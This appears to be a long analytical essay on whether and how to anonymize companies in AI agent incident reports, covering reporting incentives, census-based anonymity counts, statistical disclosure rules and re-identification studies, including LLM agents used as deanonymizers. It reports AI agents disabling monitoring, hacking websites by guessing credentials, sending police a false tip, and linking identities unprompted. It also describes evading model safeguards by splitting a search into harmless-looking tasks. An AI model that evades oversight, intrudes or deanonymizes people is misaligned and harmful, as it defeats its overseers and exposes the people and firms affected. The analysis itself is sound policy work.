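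Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and treats this as a sign of serious gaps in its monitoring. Other deployers need this kind of detail, but a company's lawyers will notice that it has now appeared in a complaint.

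But silence would not have kept OpenAI out of court. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, and the state began investigating soon afterwards (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

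Google kept quiet for longer about a security test in May 2026, during which its Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the websites of three companies. Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a September report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) briefly summarizes. Google says that the model stopped each time. The timing fits Dye's model, in which a company comes forward when others already suspect something. But reporters watch the largest AI developers closely, and they might never approach an insurer with a faulty claims agent.

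### Whether anonymity increases reporting

Defenders of anonymized reports often argue that companies would otherwise report nothing. Testing this claim requires separating the effect of anonymity from that of the other protections reporting schemes offer with it.

| Protection | Who may know the company's name | What the company still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody outside the company | Every cost, if someone identifies it |
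| Confidentiality | Whoever receives the report | Every cost, if the name leaks or a court orders its release |
| Immunity | Possibly everyone | Any cost that the immunity does not cover, such as lost customers |
| Privilege | Possibly everyone | Fines, lost customers, and lawsuits that rely on other evidence |

An anonymized public report normally depends on confidentiality, since its publisher knows the name.

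Aviation schemes combine several of these protections. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from reports by pilots and other staff, and the US aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. In 2001, Denmark promised its air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made reporting compulsory. The controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but Denmark made all three changes at once, so the effect of confidentiality alone cannot be determined from these figures.

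Hiding names may not be enough, because the fear of reprisal that Wei and Heim describe persists even when nobody collects names. In medicine, a 2005 US law instead prevents patients from using a hospital's confidential safety analysis in most lawsuits, though they can still access their own medical records.

Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews with lawyers come closer to isolating the effect of legal protection. In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that more than 75% produced none afterwards. Another had received none since. The public did not normally see such reports in either period, so the change is more likely to reflect fear of lawsuits than fear of publicity. However, this evidence rests on the lawyers' recollections in interviews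 held after the ruling.

The evidence that anonymity itself leads more organizations to report is at best suggestive. The VERIS Community Database, one of the sources Amir and colleagues used, holds thousands of breach records without naming most of the companies, while listed US companies disclosed only about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015. But the database also covers private companies, and security firms supplied many of its records, so its size does not show that anonymity persuaded victims to come forward.

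The number of reports is also an incomplete measure. Ezell and colleagues observe that AI incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, because contributions are voluntary. A scheme could receive twice as many reports after promising anonymity and still lack the records that explain a failure.

Evidence about pilots and nurses also applies only partly to companies. Employees mostly fear their employer or a licensing authority, and a reporting scheme can keep their names from both. A company fears customers, investors and attackers, and an anonymized report may hide its identity from them. But it also fears regulators and plaintiffs, who can force it to produce documents once they suspect something. Aviation's experience is therefore a better guide to whether the insurer's engineers would report a problem than to whether the insurer would.

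### Who pays for a company's anonymity

Critics of anonymity object that it protects careless companies. In the study by Amir and colleagues, companies that hid attacks had weaker governance and fewer financial analysts following them than companies that disclosed attacks. An offer of anonymity is likely to appeal most to companies like those that hid attacks. If they would otherwise have published a report under their own names, the public loses information, which is an argument against the offer. But the public gains an account of a severe incident and loses nothing if they would otherwise have kept quiet. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the company would have done without the offer, which outsiders can rarely know.

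Secrecy can also benefit insiders. In later research on US cyberattacks, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by insiders when companies withheld the news. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report an attack than when the decision was left to them. An anonymized report creates a similar opportunity, because the insurer's executives would know that it described their company and could sell shares before investors worked it out. A clear legal duty to disclose would reduce that temptation, but it would also limit how long the company could remain anonymous.

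The people harmed have a stronger right to the name than the general public does. A patient must know that an agent wrongly denied her claim before she can appeal on that ground, and a clinic must know before it can bill again. Lowenstein Sandler points out that at least some of the organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Anthropic held the main evidence, and it began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic had published an anonymized account without contacting the three organizations, they might not have recognized themselves in it.

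Private notice can satisfy this claim without public naming, provided it comes quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic contacted each government agency whose website its models had misused and left the agencies' names out of its October report, citing security and the organizations' requests. Philadelphia's police, who had received a false homicide tip from one of the models, complained that it took two months to detect and report the incident.

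Private notice does not help customers whom the agent did not harm. An employer choosing a health plan would want to know which insurer let an agent deny claims for three days without review, but it cannot learn this from a report that keeps the insurer anonymous. The employer also cannot reward the insurers that supervise their agents well.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose to make companies more candid without excusing them by legally protecting an investigation's working documents, whether or not a lawyer took part, while requiring the company to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for agents, the insurer's engineers could write freely about what they should have checked, and patients could still obtain the facts about the tool update and the missing review and sue over them. But plaintiffs would lose some of the frankest evidence of negligence. The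 rule also wouldn't protect the insurer's identity, so the publisher would still have to decide whether to name it.

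## Counting the organizations that fit a sector and size

Before deciding, the publisher can estimate how many companies a reader would have to choose among. It picks the population that the company belongs to, counts the members that match the sector and size in the report, and reduces the count for each further detail. The remaining count is *F*, and a searcher with no better clue has a 1/*F* chance of picking the right company.

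### Choosing the population

For a US company, the first count comes from Statistics of U.S. Businesses (SUSB), the Census Bureau's annual tables of employers by industry, place and size. The Bureau classifies employers under the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which gives health insurers the code 524114.

An industry code that is too broad overstates how many organizations fit the description. For 2005, the Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses* lists 137,429 firms under code 524, insurance carriers and related activities. That total includes agencies that sell policies but don't decide medical claims, so no reader of a report about wrongful denials would suspect them. Mewayz's *Direct Health and Medical Insurance Carriers*, an undated industry page from a software vendor, puts the number of firms under the narrower code 524114 at 1,071. The publisher should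 count only the companies where the incident could have happened, even if the report describes the company only as "an insurer".

SUSB also leaves out some organizations that pay medical claims. According to the Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Methodology*, the series excludes most government employers, as well as pension, health and welfare funds. If the publisher describes the organization as "a health plan", they have to add the missing claim payers to the count by hand.

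The Census Bureau publishes the figures two to two and a half years after the reference year, according to its *About this Program*, and the tables for 2022 came out in 2025. Two insurers that have merged in the meantime are still counted separately.

### What the size classes measure

The Census Bureau distinguishes between three terms that people often use interchangeably. An establishment is a single location. An enterprise is a whole company, including all the US establishments under common ownership. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* defines a firm as the part of an enterprise that operates in one industry and one area. SUSB counts firms but assigns each to a size class by the employment of the entire enterprise.

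Suppose a supermarket chain with 80,000 employees owns a health insurer with 300. SUSB counts that insurer among the health insurance firms with 5,000 or more employees. A reader looking for "a US health insurer with over 5,000 employees" would probably skip it, so the official count can be higher than the number of insurers the reader would consider.

Geography can inflate the count too. An enterprise with offices in twelve states counts as one firm in each of them, and the Census Bureau warns that adding up the state counts overstates the number of different firms. A publisher therefore cannot find the number of large insurers with head offices in the Midwest by adding up the counts for the Midwestern states.

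SUSB defines "employees" more narrowly than a company's website does. It counts full-time and part-time staff on the US payroll in the pay period that includes 12 March. It leaves out staff abroad, and a firm that leases workers to an insurer may report them as its own. An insurer that advertises 6,000 employees could therefore have fewer than 5,000 in the official data. Searchers will mostly use the advertised figure, so the publisher should check companies near the boundary using that figure.

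Mewayz gives total employment in the health insurance industry as 545,227, so at most about 109 firms could have 5,000 or more workers each. The true number must be well below that, because smaller insurers also employ some of those workers and the biggest insurers have far more than 5,000 each. At most ten firms could have 50,000 or more. Subsidiaries of large groups, like the supermarket's insurer, would add to these counts.

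A publisher would take the exact number of health insurers with more than 5,000 employees from the spreadsheets that accompany the Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry* (2025). The calculations below assume there are 40.

Small businesses are far more numerous than large ones. In health care, the Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses* for 2005 shows 307,428 firms with fewer than five employees, about half of all firms in the field, and only 3,751 with 500 or more. There are also a great many small law offices, and they do much the same work as one another.

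### Narrowing the count

Each further detail in the report fits only a share of the companies. If *N* companies match the sector and size, and two more details fit shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the expected number of companies that match everything is

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂

with another factor for each additional detail. Suppose the invented report also placed the insurer in the Midwest. Apart from the rate of AI use, every number in the calculation is an assumption.

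| Detail | Share that fits | Basis | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health insurer with over 5,000 employees | n/a | Assumed count | 40 |
| Head office in the Midwest | 25% | Assumed | 10 |
| Uses AI | 60% | Census survey | 6 |
| Runs an agent on claims | 50% of AI users | Assumed | 3 |
| The agent runs on Model M | 40% of those | Assumed | 1.2 |

Leaving out the region would raise the expected number of matching organizations from 1.2 to 4.8, and leaving out the model as well would raise it to 12.

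The 60% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. It found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance and two other sectors used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The upper end is the better choice because AI use has grown since then. A chart of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 17.3% of all US businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% did in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, although the Bureau reworded its question in between.

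That national rate would be wrong for a large insurer. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Willison (2026) charted the Bureau's October figures by size and found an average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. For finance and insurance firms of all sizes, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 33.9% in early May. Both rates are below 60% because neither is limited to very large financial firms.

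Surveys also differ in what they count as AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with an estimate of 78% from a survey of senior leaders. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, and that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organizations regularly used AI. Using 90% instead of 60% would change the last row of the table to 1.8, and using the Census rate for all businesses would change it to 0.5.

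None of these surveys measures the use of agents separately from other AI. An insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot uses AI, but it could not have had this incident. The publisher therefore has to assume what share of insurers run agents on claims, and should try both a high and a low value.

Searchers also differ in which companies they can rule out. A stranger may know where all 40 insurers have their head offices but not which of them use AI agents for claims, and so could only narrow the list to ten. A supplier of claims software knows who most of its competitors' customers are and could narrow it to one or two. The publisher should count the candidates twice, once using public information and once using what people in the industry know.

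By the same estimate, a small medical practice is much better protected. According to the Census Bureau's May figures, fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI. If only 2% of the 307,428 small health care firms run an agent of the relevant kind, and the assumed shares for the region and Model M stay the same, about 615 practices would still fit.

### Why an expected count of one is too simple

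An expected count of 1.2 does not mean that there are 1.2 candidates. The report is about a real company, so at least one insurer fits. Each of the other 39 fits with a probability of 3%, the product of the four shares. The expected size of the anonymity set is therefore

1 + (39 × 0.03) = 2.17

The set will often be smaller than this average. The chance that none of the other 39 insurers fits is 0.97³⁹, or about 30%, which would leave only one possible subject. A searcher who finds every insurer in the set and picks one at random would be right 59% of the time, averaged over all possible set sizes.

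This multiplication assumes that the details are independent, meaning that a company that fits one is no more or less likely to fit another. That is rarely true of real companies. Suppose a claims-software supplier in Ohio has sold the same agent, built on Model M, to five of the ten Midwestern insurers. Five companies then fit the report, four times the expected number. If the supplier instead sells mainly on the coasts and has one large customer in the Midwest, only that customer fits. The national shares could be the same in both cases.

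To allow for this, the publisher should measure each share among the companies that fit the earlier details. The second factor should be the share of Midwestern insurers that use AI, and the last should be the share of those insurers' claims agents that run on Model M. The 60% figure is closer to this than the national rate is, because it covers very large firms in finance. No published survey narrows the group much further.

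With only ten insurers left, the publisher does not need a survey. It can list them by name, find out what it can about each, and cross off those that do not fit. The formula is most useful for seeing early on which details narrow the candidates most, and for sectors with too many organizations to list. The publisher should keep its list private because it names the organizations the report could be about.

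### When one candidate stands out

Suppose ten insurers fit, and a well-informed reader gives one of them a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The formula 1/*F* puts the risk at 10%, but a reader who names the most likely insurer will be right half the time. The risk in such a case is the largest probability for any single company, regardless of how many unlikely companies also fit.

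Averages can conceal the problem. One common summary uses entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, to convert a set of unequally likely candidates into an equivalent number of equally likely ones. For these ten insurers that number is six, which suggests a one in six chance of identifying the right company. But a reader who guesses the most likely one has a one in two chance of being right.

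The publisher can estimate the probabilities from how much work each company's agents do. If all claims agents make mistakes at the same rate, and one insurer's agents process half of the claims, they will make about half of the mistakes. Anything else a reader knows, such as a news story that resembles the report, changes the probabilities further.

The actual insurer may be one of the other nine, in which case the reader gives it a probability of less than 6%. That insurer is safer than the formula implies, but the leading candidate takes the blame for an incident it had nothing to do with. It is safer to set the level of detail by the largest probability, whichever company it belongs to. If a publisher gave the sector and size only when the company was not the obvious suspect, readers who noticed the habit could rule out the obvious suspect every time.

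### Why companies are harder to hide than people

Methods for anonymizing people rely on most people being similar to many others. A publisher that replaces an exact age with a ten-year band puts almost anyone in a group of millions. Company sizes are much more uneven. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Releases Frequently Asked Questions About Small Businesses 2026* (2026), 99.9% of US businesses were small in February 2026, but they employed only 45.9% of private-sector workers, while the remaining 0.1% employed the majority.

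An older Census Bureau table lists 684 US companies with 5,000 to 9,999 employees and 668 with 10,000 or more. On those figures, a report that said only "a US company with over 5,000 employees" would have had about 1,350 candidates. Dividing them among dozens of industries leaves few in each.

Widening a size class protects the largest companies less than widening an age band protects people. Sweeney's method would hide a very old patient among younger ones by widening the age band, and readers would not know which of them to suspect. If a publisher widens "over 100,000 employees" to "over 5,000", more companies fit the description, but readers still think of the largest ones first. An insurer with 6,000 employees gains more protection from the same wording, because most readers will start with larger insurers.

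Famous organizations also take less searching to identify. Many Americans could name several big health insurers from memory, while few people could name a random resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts. GAO's *Concentration in Health Insurance Markets*, an interactive map from the audit office of the US Congress, lists the number of health insurers in each state, the largest one and its market share. If a report also gives the state, a reader can look up both the number of candidates and the most likely one.

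Publishers of medical data could not afford the registers needed for this kind of count, but registers of large companies are cheap or free. That helps someone trying to identify a company as much as it helps the publisher. Small companies are harder to identify than many individuals, provided the report does not place them in a small town. There may be thousands of two-lawyer offices in the country but only one in a given county.

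### How statistical offices protect companies

Government statisticians have dealt with this unevenness for decades, because their business tables can expose a dominant company. Their simplest rule is a minimum count. Since the 2017 edition, the Census Bureau has omitted any SUSB cell with fewer than three firms. If a cell contained two firms and showed their combined payroll, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. If the cell for the company in its report is missing, an incident publisher can take this as a warning that the cell may contain no more than two companies.

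Requiring a minimum number of contributors does not protect a company that dominates the total. Suppose a regulator wants to publish the number of claims that agents at a state's health insurers wrongly denied in one quarter. The total is 1,000, of which the largest insurer accounts for 700, the second for 250 and ten others for the remaining 50. With twelve contributors, the figure passes a minimum of three. But the second insurer can subtract its own 250 from 1,000 and conclude that the largest had at most 750, which is about 7% above the true number.

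The p% rule prevents this. It tells the office to withhold a total *T* if the companies other than the two largest contribute less than *p* percent of the largest company's figure:

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Here *x*₁ is the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest. With *p* set at 10, the left side is 1,000 − 700 − 250 = 50, and the right side is 10% of 700, or 70. Since 50 is less than 70, the small insurers' contributions don't obscure the largest one enough, and the regulator withholds the total.

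A related test, the (*n*, *k*) rule, withholds a total when the *n* largest companies account for more than *k* percent of it. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in k-anonymity.) If *n* is 2 and *k* is 90, the regulator again withholds the figure, because the two largest insurers account for 95%. The Census Bureau protected SUSB with one of these two rules until 2007.

Withholding one figure is often not enough, because readers can calculate it from the others. If a summary lists 20 incidents in total, 11 at banks and 8 at retailers, and leaves the insurers' cell blank, readers can subtract to find that insurers had one. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes the usual remedy, complementary suppression, which means withholding more cells until readers can no longer calculate the missing figure. In this example, the regulator would also have to withhold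 the figure for banks or retailers.

Since 2007 the Bureau has used noise infusion for SUSB. It multiplies each establishment's payroll and employment by a random factor before adding them up, which changes most totals only slightly, and marks each total with the size of the distortion. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, adopted a policy against this method. *A new threat to economic data*, from the think tank EIG, quotes the policy as making "coarsening," or generalization, the preferred form of protection. EIG points out that noise makes it possible to publish very detailed job statistics.

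Officials defended the change as a choice between detail, accuracy and confidentiality, and said accuracy now comes first, according to *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), an account by The Census Project, which represents users of census data. Critics at the same event replied that the policy dictates a method, which the agencies' experts should choose. The case for coarsening is stronger for a single incident report. Changing 1,840 wrongful denials to 1,790 would confuse someone comparing the report with the insurer's records, but it would also put a false number in a safety document. The publisher could instead write "more than 1,000", which is vaguer but still true.

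A statistical office also hides different information from an incident publisher. Everyone may know which insurers are included in a total, and the office hides how much each contributed. An incident publisher describes what happened but hides which company was responsible. The minimum of three was designed to hide contributions, and it would be a poor target for hiding identities, since a searcher who picks one of three equally likely candidates has a one in three chance of being right. The dominance rules are more useful to an incident publisher because they focus on the largest company in the group. If one insurer handles 700 of every 1,000 claims that agents process, a reader who names it after an incident will be right about 70% of the time, again assuming equal error rates.

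### Descriptions that protect and descriptions that don't

The table applies these counts to several ways of describing a company. It assumes a reader with public information only.

| Description | Companies that fit | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A health care practice with fewer than five employees | About 307,000 (2005) | Strong |
| A US company with over 5,000 employees | About 1,350 (older figures) | Strong, if the story does not reveal the sector |
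| A US health insurer | About 1,070 | Good for a small insurer, weak for a famous one |
| A US health insurer with over 5,000 employees | 40 (assumed) | Moderate for a lesser-known insurer, weak for a famous one |
| One of the ten largest US health insurers | 10 | Weak |
| A Midwestern health insurer with over 5,000 employees and a claims agent on Model M | Two on average (assumed shares) | Almost none |
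| The largest health insurer in a named state | 1 | None |

Describing a company by sector and size protects its identity when many companies fit the description and none of them stands out. Small companies in common lines of work usually meet both conditions, but large companies rarely do. Words such as "leading" or "major" make large companies easier to identify by narrowing the description to the few names readers already know. "A leading AI developer," for example, offers little anonymity because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

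As the second row shows, dropping the sector can sometimes protect an organization's identity more than blurring its size. This does not help the invented insurer, because its denied claims reveal its sector. Its publisher would do better to remove the region and, if other deployers don't need it, the name of the model. About a dozen insurers would then fit the description, based on the assumed shares, but this will not hide the insurer if it is the best known of them.

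## Linking the rest of the story to outside records

A dozen insurers share the company's sector and size, but an incident with the same three days in March, the same count and the same faulty update probably happened at only one of them. If a newspaper or court filing describes that incident and names the insurer, a searcher can identify the company no matter how many others are in the sector.

### From a detail to a name

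The searcher starts by asking who else would have recorded each detail. The dates of the invented incident also appear on patients' denial letters, in clinics' complaints and perhaps in the tool supplier's public list of updates. The count of 1,840 might appear in a filing to a state regulator. The searcher next looks for records that share the rarest detail and checks whether the other details match. A news story about 1,840 denied claims in June is probably about a different incident, unless one of the texts has an error. A careful searcher then looks for a second source that points to the same company, and for facts that would rule that company out.

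Almost every record has a date, so dates are easy to compare, but a matching date alone is rarely enough to identify an incident. Exact numbers are less likely to match by chance. If two accounts of claims errors both give the figure 1,840, a reader can be fairly confident that they describe the same incident.

Quotations are the easiest to look up, because a search engine can find the exact words. If the report quoted a sentence from the agent's denial letters and a patient had posted her letter online, a search for that sentence could find the letter. An unusual event can be recognized without a quotation. If the agent had written its denials in rhyme, people would remember it, and deleting the dates and the count from the report would do little to hide the incident.

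### News stories and hospital records

In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) measured how often such links succeed. Washington State sold a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 for $50. It contained no names but gave each patient's sex, age, ZIP code, hospital and diagnoses. Sweeney collected that year's newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, most of them after road accidents. The stories identified 81 people treated in Washington. She looked up ZIP codes and birth dates in public records, then used a computer to compare what she knew about each person with the hospital file.

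The file gave the month of discharge and no exact dates, but it also gave the length of each stay, so she could work out roughly when a patient had arrived. A patient who left in October after six days must have arrived between 25 September and 25 October, so that record could match a newspaper report of a crash on 18 October.

A rough calculation shows why so few details are enough. The file had 5,232 records of motor vehicle accidents. If the accidents were spread evenly across the year, about 436 would match any given month, and about 218 of those patients would be men. If the men's ages were spread evenly over 80 years, fewer than three would be the right age, and knowing the hospital or ZIP code would usually leave one. The same multiplication narrowed the list of insurers, but the details of an event are usually much rarer than an insurer's having its head office in the Midwest.

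Of the 81 people, 35 (43%) matched exactly one hospital record. Another 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none, even when the search ignored one or two details. A reporter tried to phone some of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed the match. This suggests the matches are generally accurate, but even if a quarter of them were wrong, there would be about a one in ten chance that all eight checked were correct.

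Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no training in computing, statistics or medicine, and gave her five cases that the exact comparison had failed to match. The worker solved all five in two working days. In one case, a congressman's record listed the ZIP code of his campaign headquarters instead of his home. In another, a skydiver's story had few details, but other news coverage gave his age and mentioned that he lived in another state. A person can work around a mismatch that defeats an exact comparison, so a publisher shouldn't expect altering one detail of an incident to stop a determined reader.

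Ten of the 35 matched records also contained sensitive information, such as drug dependency or venereal disease, although most of these patients had been in road accidents. The insurer faces the same problem. A patient who matches her denial letter to the report already knows the insurer's name, but she and her lawyer also learn that nobody reviewed the denials, if the report includes that.

### Companies in anonymized court rulings

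The closest test on organizations comes from Switzerland, where courts publish rulings without the parties' names. In 2019 Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter tried to identify drug companies that had gone to court over the prices set by the Federal Office of Public Health. They built a database of 122,218 Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2018 and added others from a lower court and the health office. With an algorithm and manual searches, they identified the companies and medicines in 84% of the judgments in under an hour, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*. Kettiger (2022) makes clear in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* that the 84% refers only to the price disputes, not the whole database.

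The court had removed the names but left in facts about each dispute that the researchers could link to the health office's own data. Conditions for linking were unusually favorable because only drug companies bring such cases, and each case concerned a decision by an agency that publishes information about the same medicines. There is no reason to expect an 84% success rate for a software failure that no agency has recorded.

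Kettiger describes two further Swiss attempts with weaker results. One matched rulings on public contracts to the national procurement database and identified some of the companies. The other linked rulings about rail, shipping and air accidents to the official accident investigations but could not name the people involved. An agent incident could produce a similar pair of texts if, for instance, the developer and the evaluator each published an anonymized account. A reader who linked the two accounts would still lack a name but could combine their details.

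He concluded in 2022 that a general tool for identifying parties would cost too much, but that attempts in a narrow field could partly succeed. He singled out register and case numbers as a proven way to identify parties. Incident reports contain similar identifiers, such as support ticket numbers and the public identifiers of software flaws.

*Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023) describes a broader test, in which 54 law students tried to uncover information hidden in 50 anonymized rulings. They had 35 minutes and an internet connection for each ruling. The rulings hid 484 items, including names, cities and dates. Several students worked on each ruling, so they had 2,244 opportunities in total to uncover an item. They attempted 1,047 and gave a reasonably confident answer to 379. The researchers could check 294 of these answers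 and confirmed 262.

Company names were about as vulnerable as people's names. Based on the study's rounded percentages, the students uncovered a company's name in roughly 10% of their opportunities and a person's name in roughly 8%. Part of that small gap arose because they tried to uncover company names more often.

News sites made up 23% of the sources that students used, and the websites of the people or organizations involved made up 21%. Deuber and colleagues checked the answers and found that about half of the justifications relied on some other fact that fitted only one candidate. For example, an unnamed athlete is easy to identify if the ruling mentions that he came fifth in a particular tournament. Others relied on slips. Some rulings hid a name in one place but left it in another, and sometimes a higher or lower court published what the other court had removed. In one case, a party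 to the dispute had put the original ruling online. The publisher of an incident report can fix its own slips, but it cannot control what the insurer's supplier or a clinic publishes.

On average, one student picked at random found 45% of the items that the whole group uncovered in a ruling, and four students found 95%. So if a publisher asks one colleague to try to identify the company and the colleague can't, that is only weak evidence that others couldn't.

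Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, reports a harder test, in which six people attacked ten German rulings chosen because they contained many quasi-identifiers. They identified no private individuals, but they did identify an insurance company from the format of a case reference. A publisher who replaces the digits of a ticket number but keeps its pattern of letters, dashes and digits could reveal a company in the same way. Evert also tested 17 rulings in more prominent cases, after replacing the identifying details with realistic invented ones. A few of these attacks succeeded, mostly because the press had covered the case.

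### From models that guess to agents that search

The first tests of whether language models could do this work were reassuring. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, asked several models to identify the people in 7,673 anonymized Swiss rulings. Two small models trained on legal texts identified one person. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, made no credible guesses on the 50 most promising rulings. The models could not look anything up and could use only what they had learned in training.

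In a second experiment, the researchers took seven rulings they had already re-identified by hand and built a tool to search about 1,700 news articles, most of them irrelevant. Given the five most relevant passages, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five of the seven cases. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in most cases for now, but warned that it would grow as models gained access to search and other tools.

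By the end of 2025, ordinary commercial models could search the web. That December, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work. A second model searched the web for each work and listed candidate publications, with reasons for and against each. Li accepted six matches after reading the interviews and publications herself. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

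Li's six matches were a quarter of the interviews she searched but only 5% of all those with scientists, most of which mentioned no published work that she could look for. When she told Anthropic, the company replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." The publisher of an incident report could not give that answer to an affected party that had never agreed to its publication.

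Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, searched 33 of the same interviews and judged that their agent had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic could verify these results for certain, so the researchers also ran a test with known answers. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent found the right person for 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The agent cost $1 to $4 per person. The paper acknowledges that users who openly link their accounts are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

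To match accounts in bulk, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step process. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, a search narrows a large pool of profiles to a shortlist, a model compares the shortlisted profiles with the posts, and a confidence score determines whether the process gives an answer. When they set the score so that 99% of the answers were correct, the process found 45.1% of the Hacker News users' LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older matching method. Without the comparison step, it found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from that step. For a large company, the sector and size given in an incident report already narrow the candidates to a shortlist.

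The same process did much worse when the posts had less in common. It matched only 2.8% of users across different film communities on Reddit, again with 99% of its answers correct.

### How much imprecision helps

Blurring details gives less protection than it appears to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known experiment on Netflix film ratings. They gave an agent the anonymous rating histories of 1,000 viewers and a few ratings by one of them, and asked it to identify that viewer's history. The researchers had shifted the dates by up to three weeks in either direction and changed about half the ratings by one star. With two ratings, GPT-5 chose the right viewer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method that experts had designed for the task. With eight ratings, it was right 99% of the time. Claude 4.5 did no better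 than the older method with two ratings but nearly as well as GPT-5 with eight.

Incident reports are less orderly than film ratings, and the agent in the experiment knew that the viewer was among the 1,000. But a publisher who changes "3 to 5 March" to "March" blurs the date about as much as the experiment did, so if four or five other details also match an outside record, the vaguer date will probably not prevent a link.

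The researchers also gave an agent messier material, with more modest results. It searched for the people behind 40 old search-engine histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and found ten whose identities the researchers could corroborate. It identified one person from 30 masked conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers could check this answer because the person belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. The agent used a rough location and employer to find a broad set of candidates, narrowed it by research topic and job, and then found that dates in the conversations matched only one person's public career history. Most of the other conversations had too few details to narrow the candidates beyond a broad group.

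The agent also found six scientists in Anthropic's interviews, although nobody knows whether they were the same six that Li found. One of them had described a philosophy of research on a public profile in nearly the same words as in the interview. Incident reports often quote engineers or managers to make the account more vivid, and these people tend to repeat favorite phrases at conferences and on social media.

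An agent may also make a link that nobody asked for. In another experiment by Ko and colleagues, agents received two small tables of customer data, one with names and one without, and exactly one customer appeared in both. The agents had to answer an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared customer in 70% to 80% of cases anyway. GPT-5 did so in at most 25% of cases, but in 80% or more when the user asked for people who appeared in both tables.

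A manager who asks an AI assistant whether an anonymized incident is relevant to the company's suppliers could therefore get a name in the answer. According to Kettiger, Switzerland's Supreme Court held in 2014 that anonymization usually protects the parties well enough if it keeps uninvolved people from discovering their identities by chance. Assistants that give names without being asked will make such discoveries more common.

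Developers can instruct their models not to identify people, but this can make the models less useful. When the user asked for a specific person, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's success at identification from 98% to 3%, but also cut the share of tasks it completed from 99% to 45%. GPT-5 lost much less of its usefulness. But Li got past commercial safeguards by splitting her search into harmless-looking tasks, and a publisher can't control which model a searcher uses or how it is set up.

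### Recognizing an unnamed model

A transcript can also reveal which model the agent used, because the agent's reasoning and messages are samples of that model's writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It correctly identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences between models were largely in word choice, and they remained when another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text.

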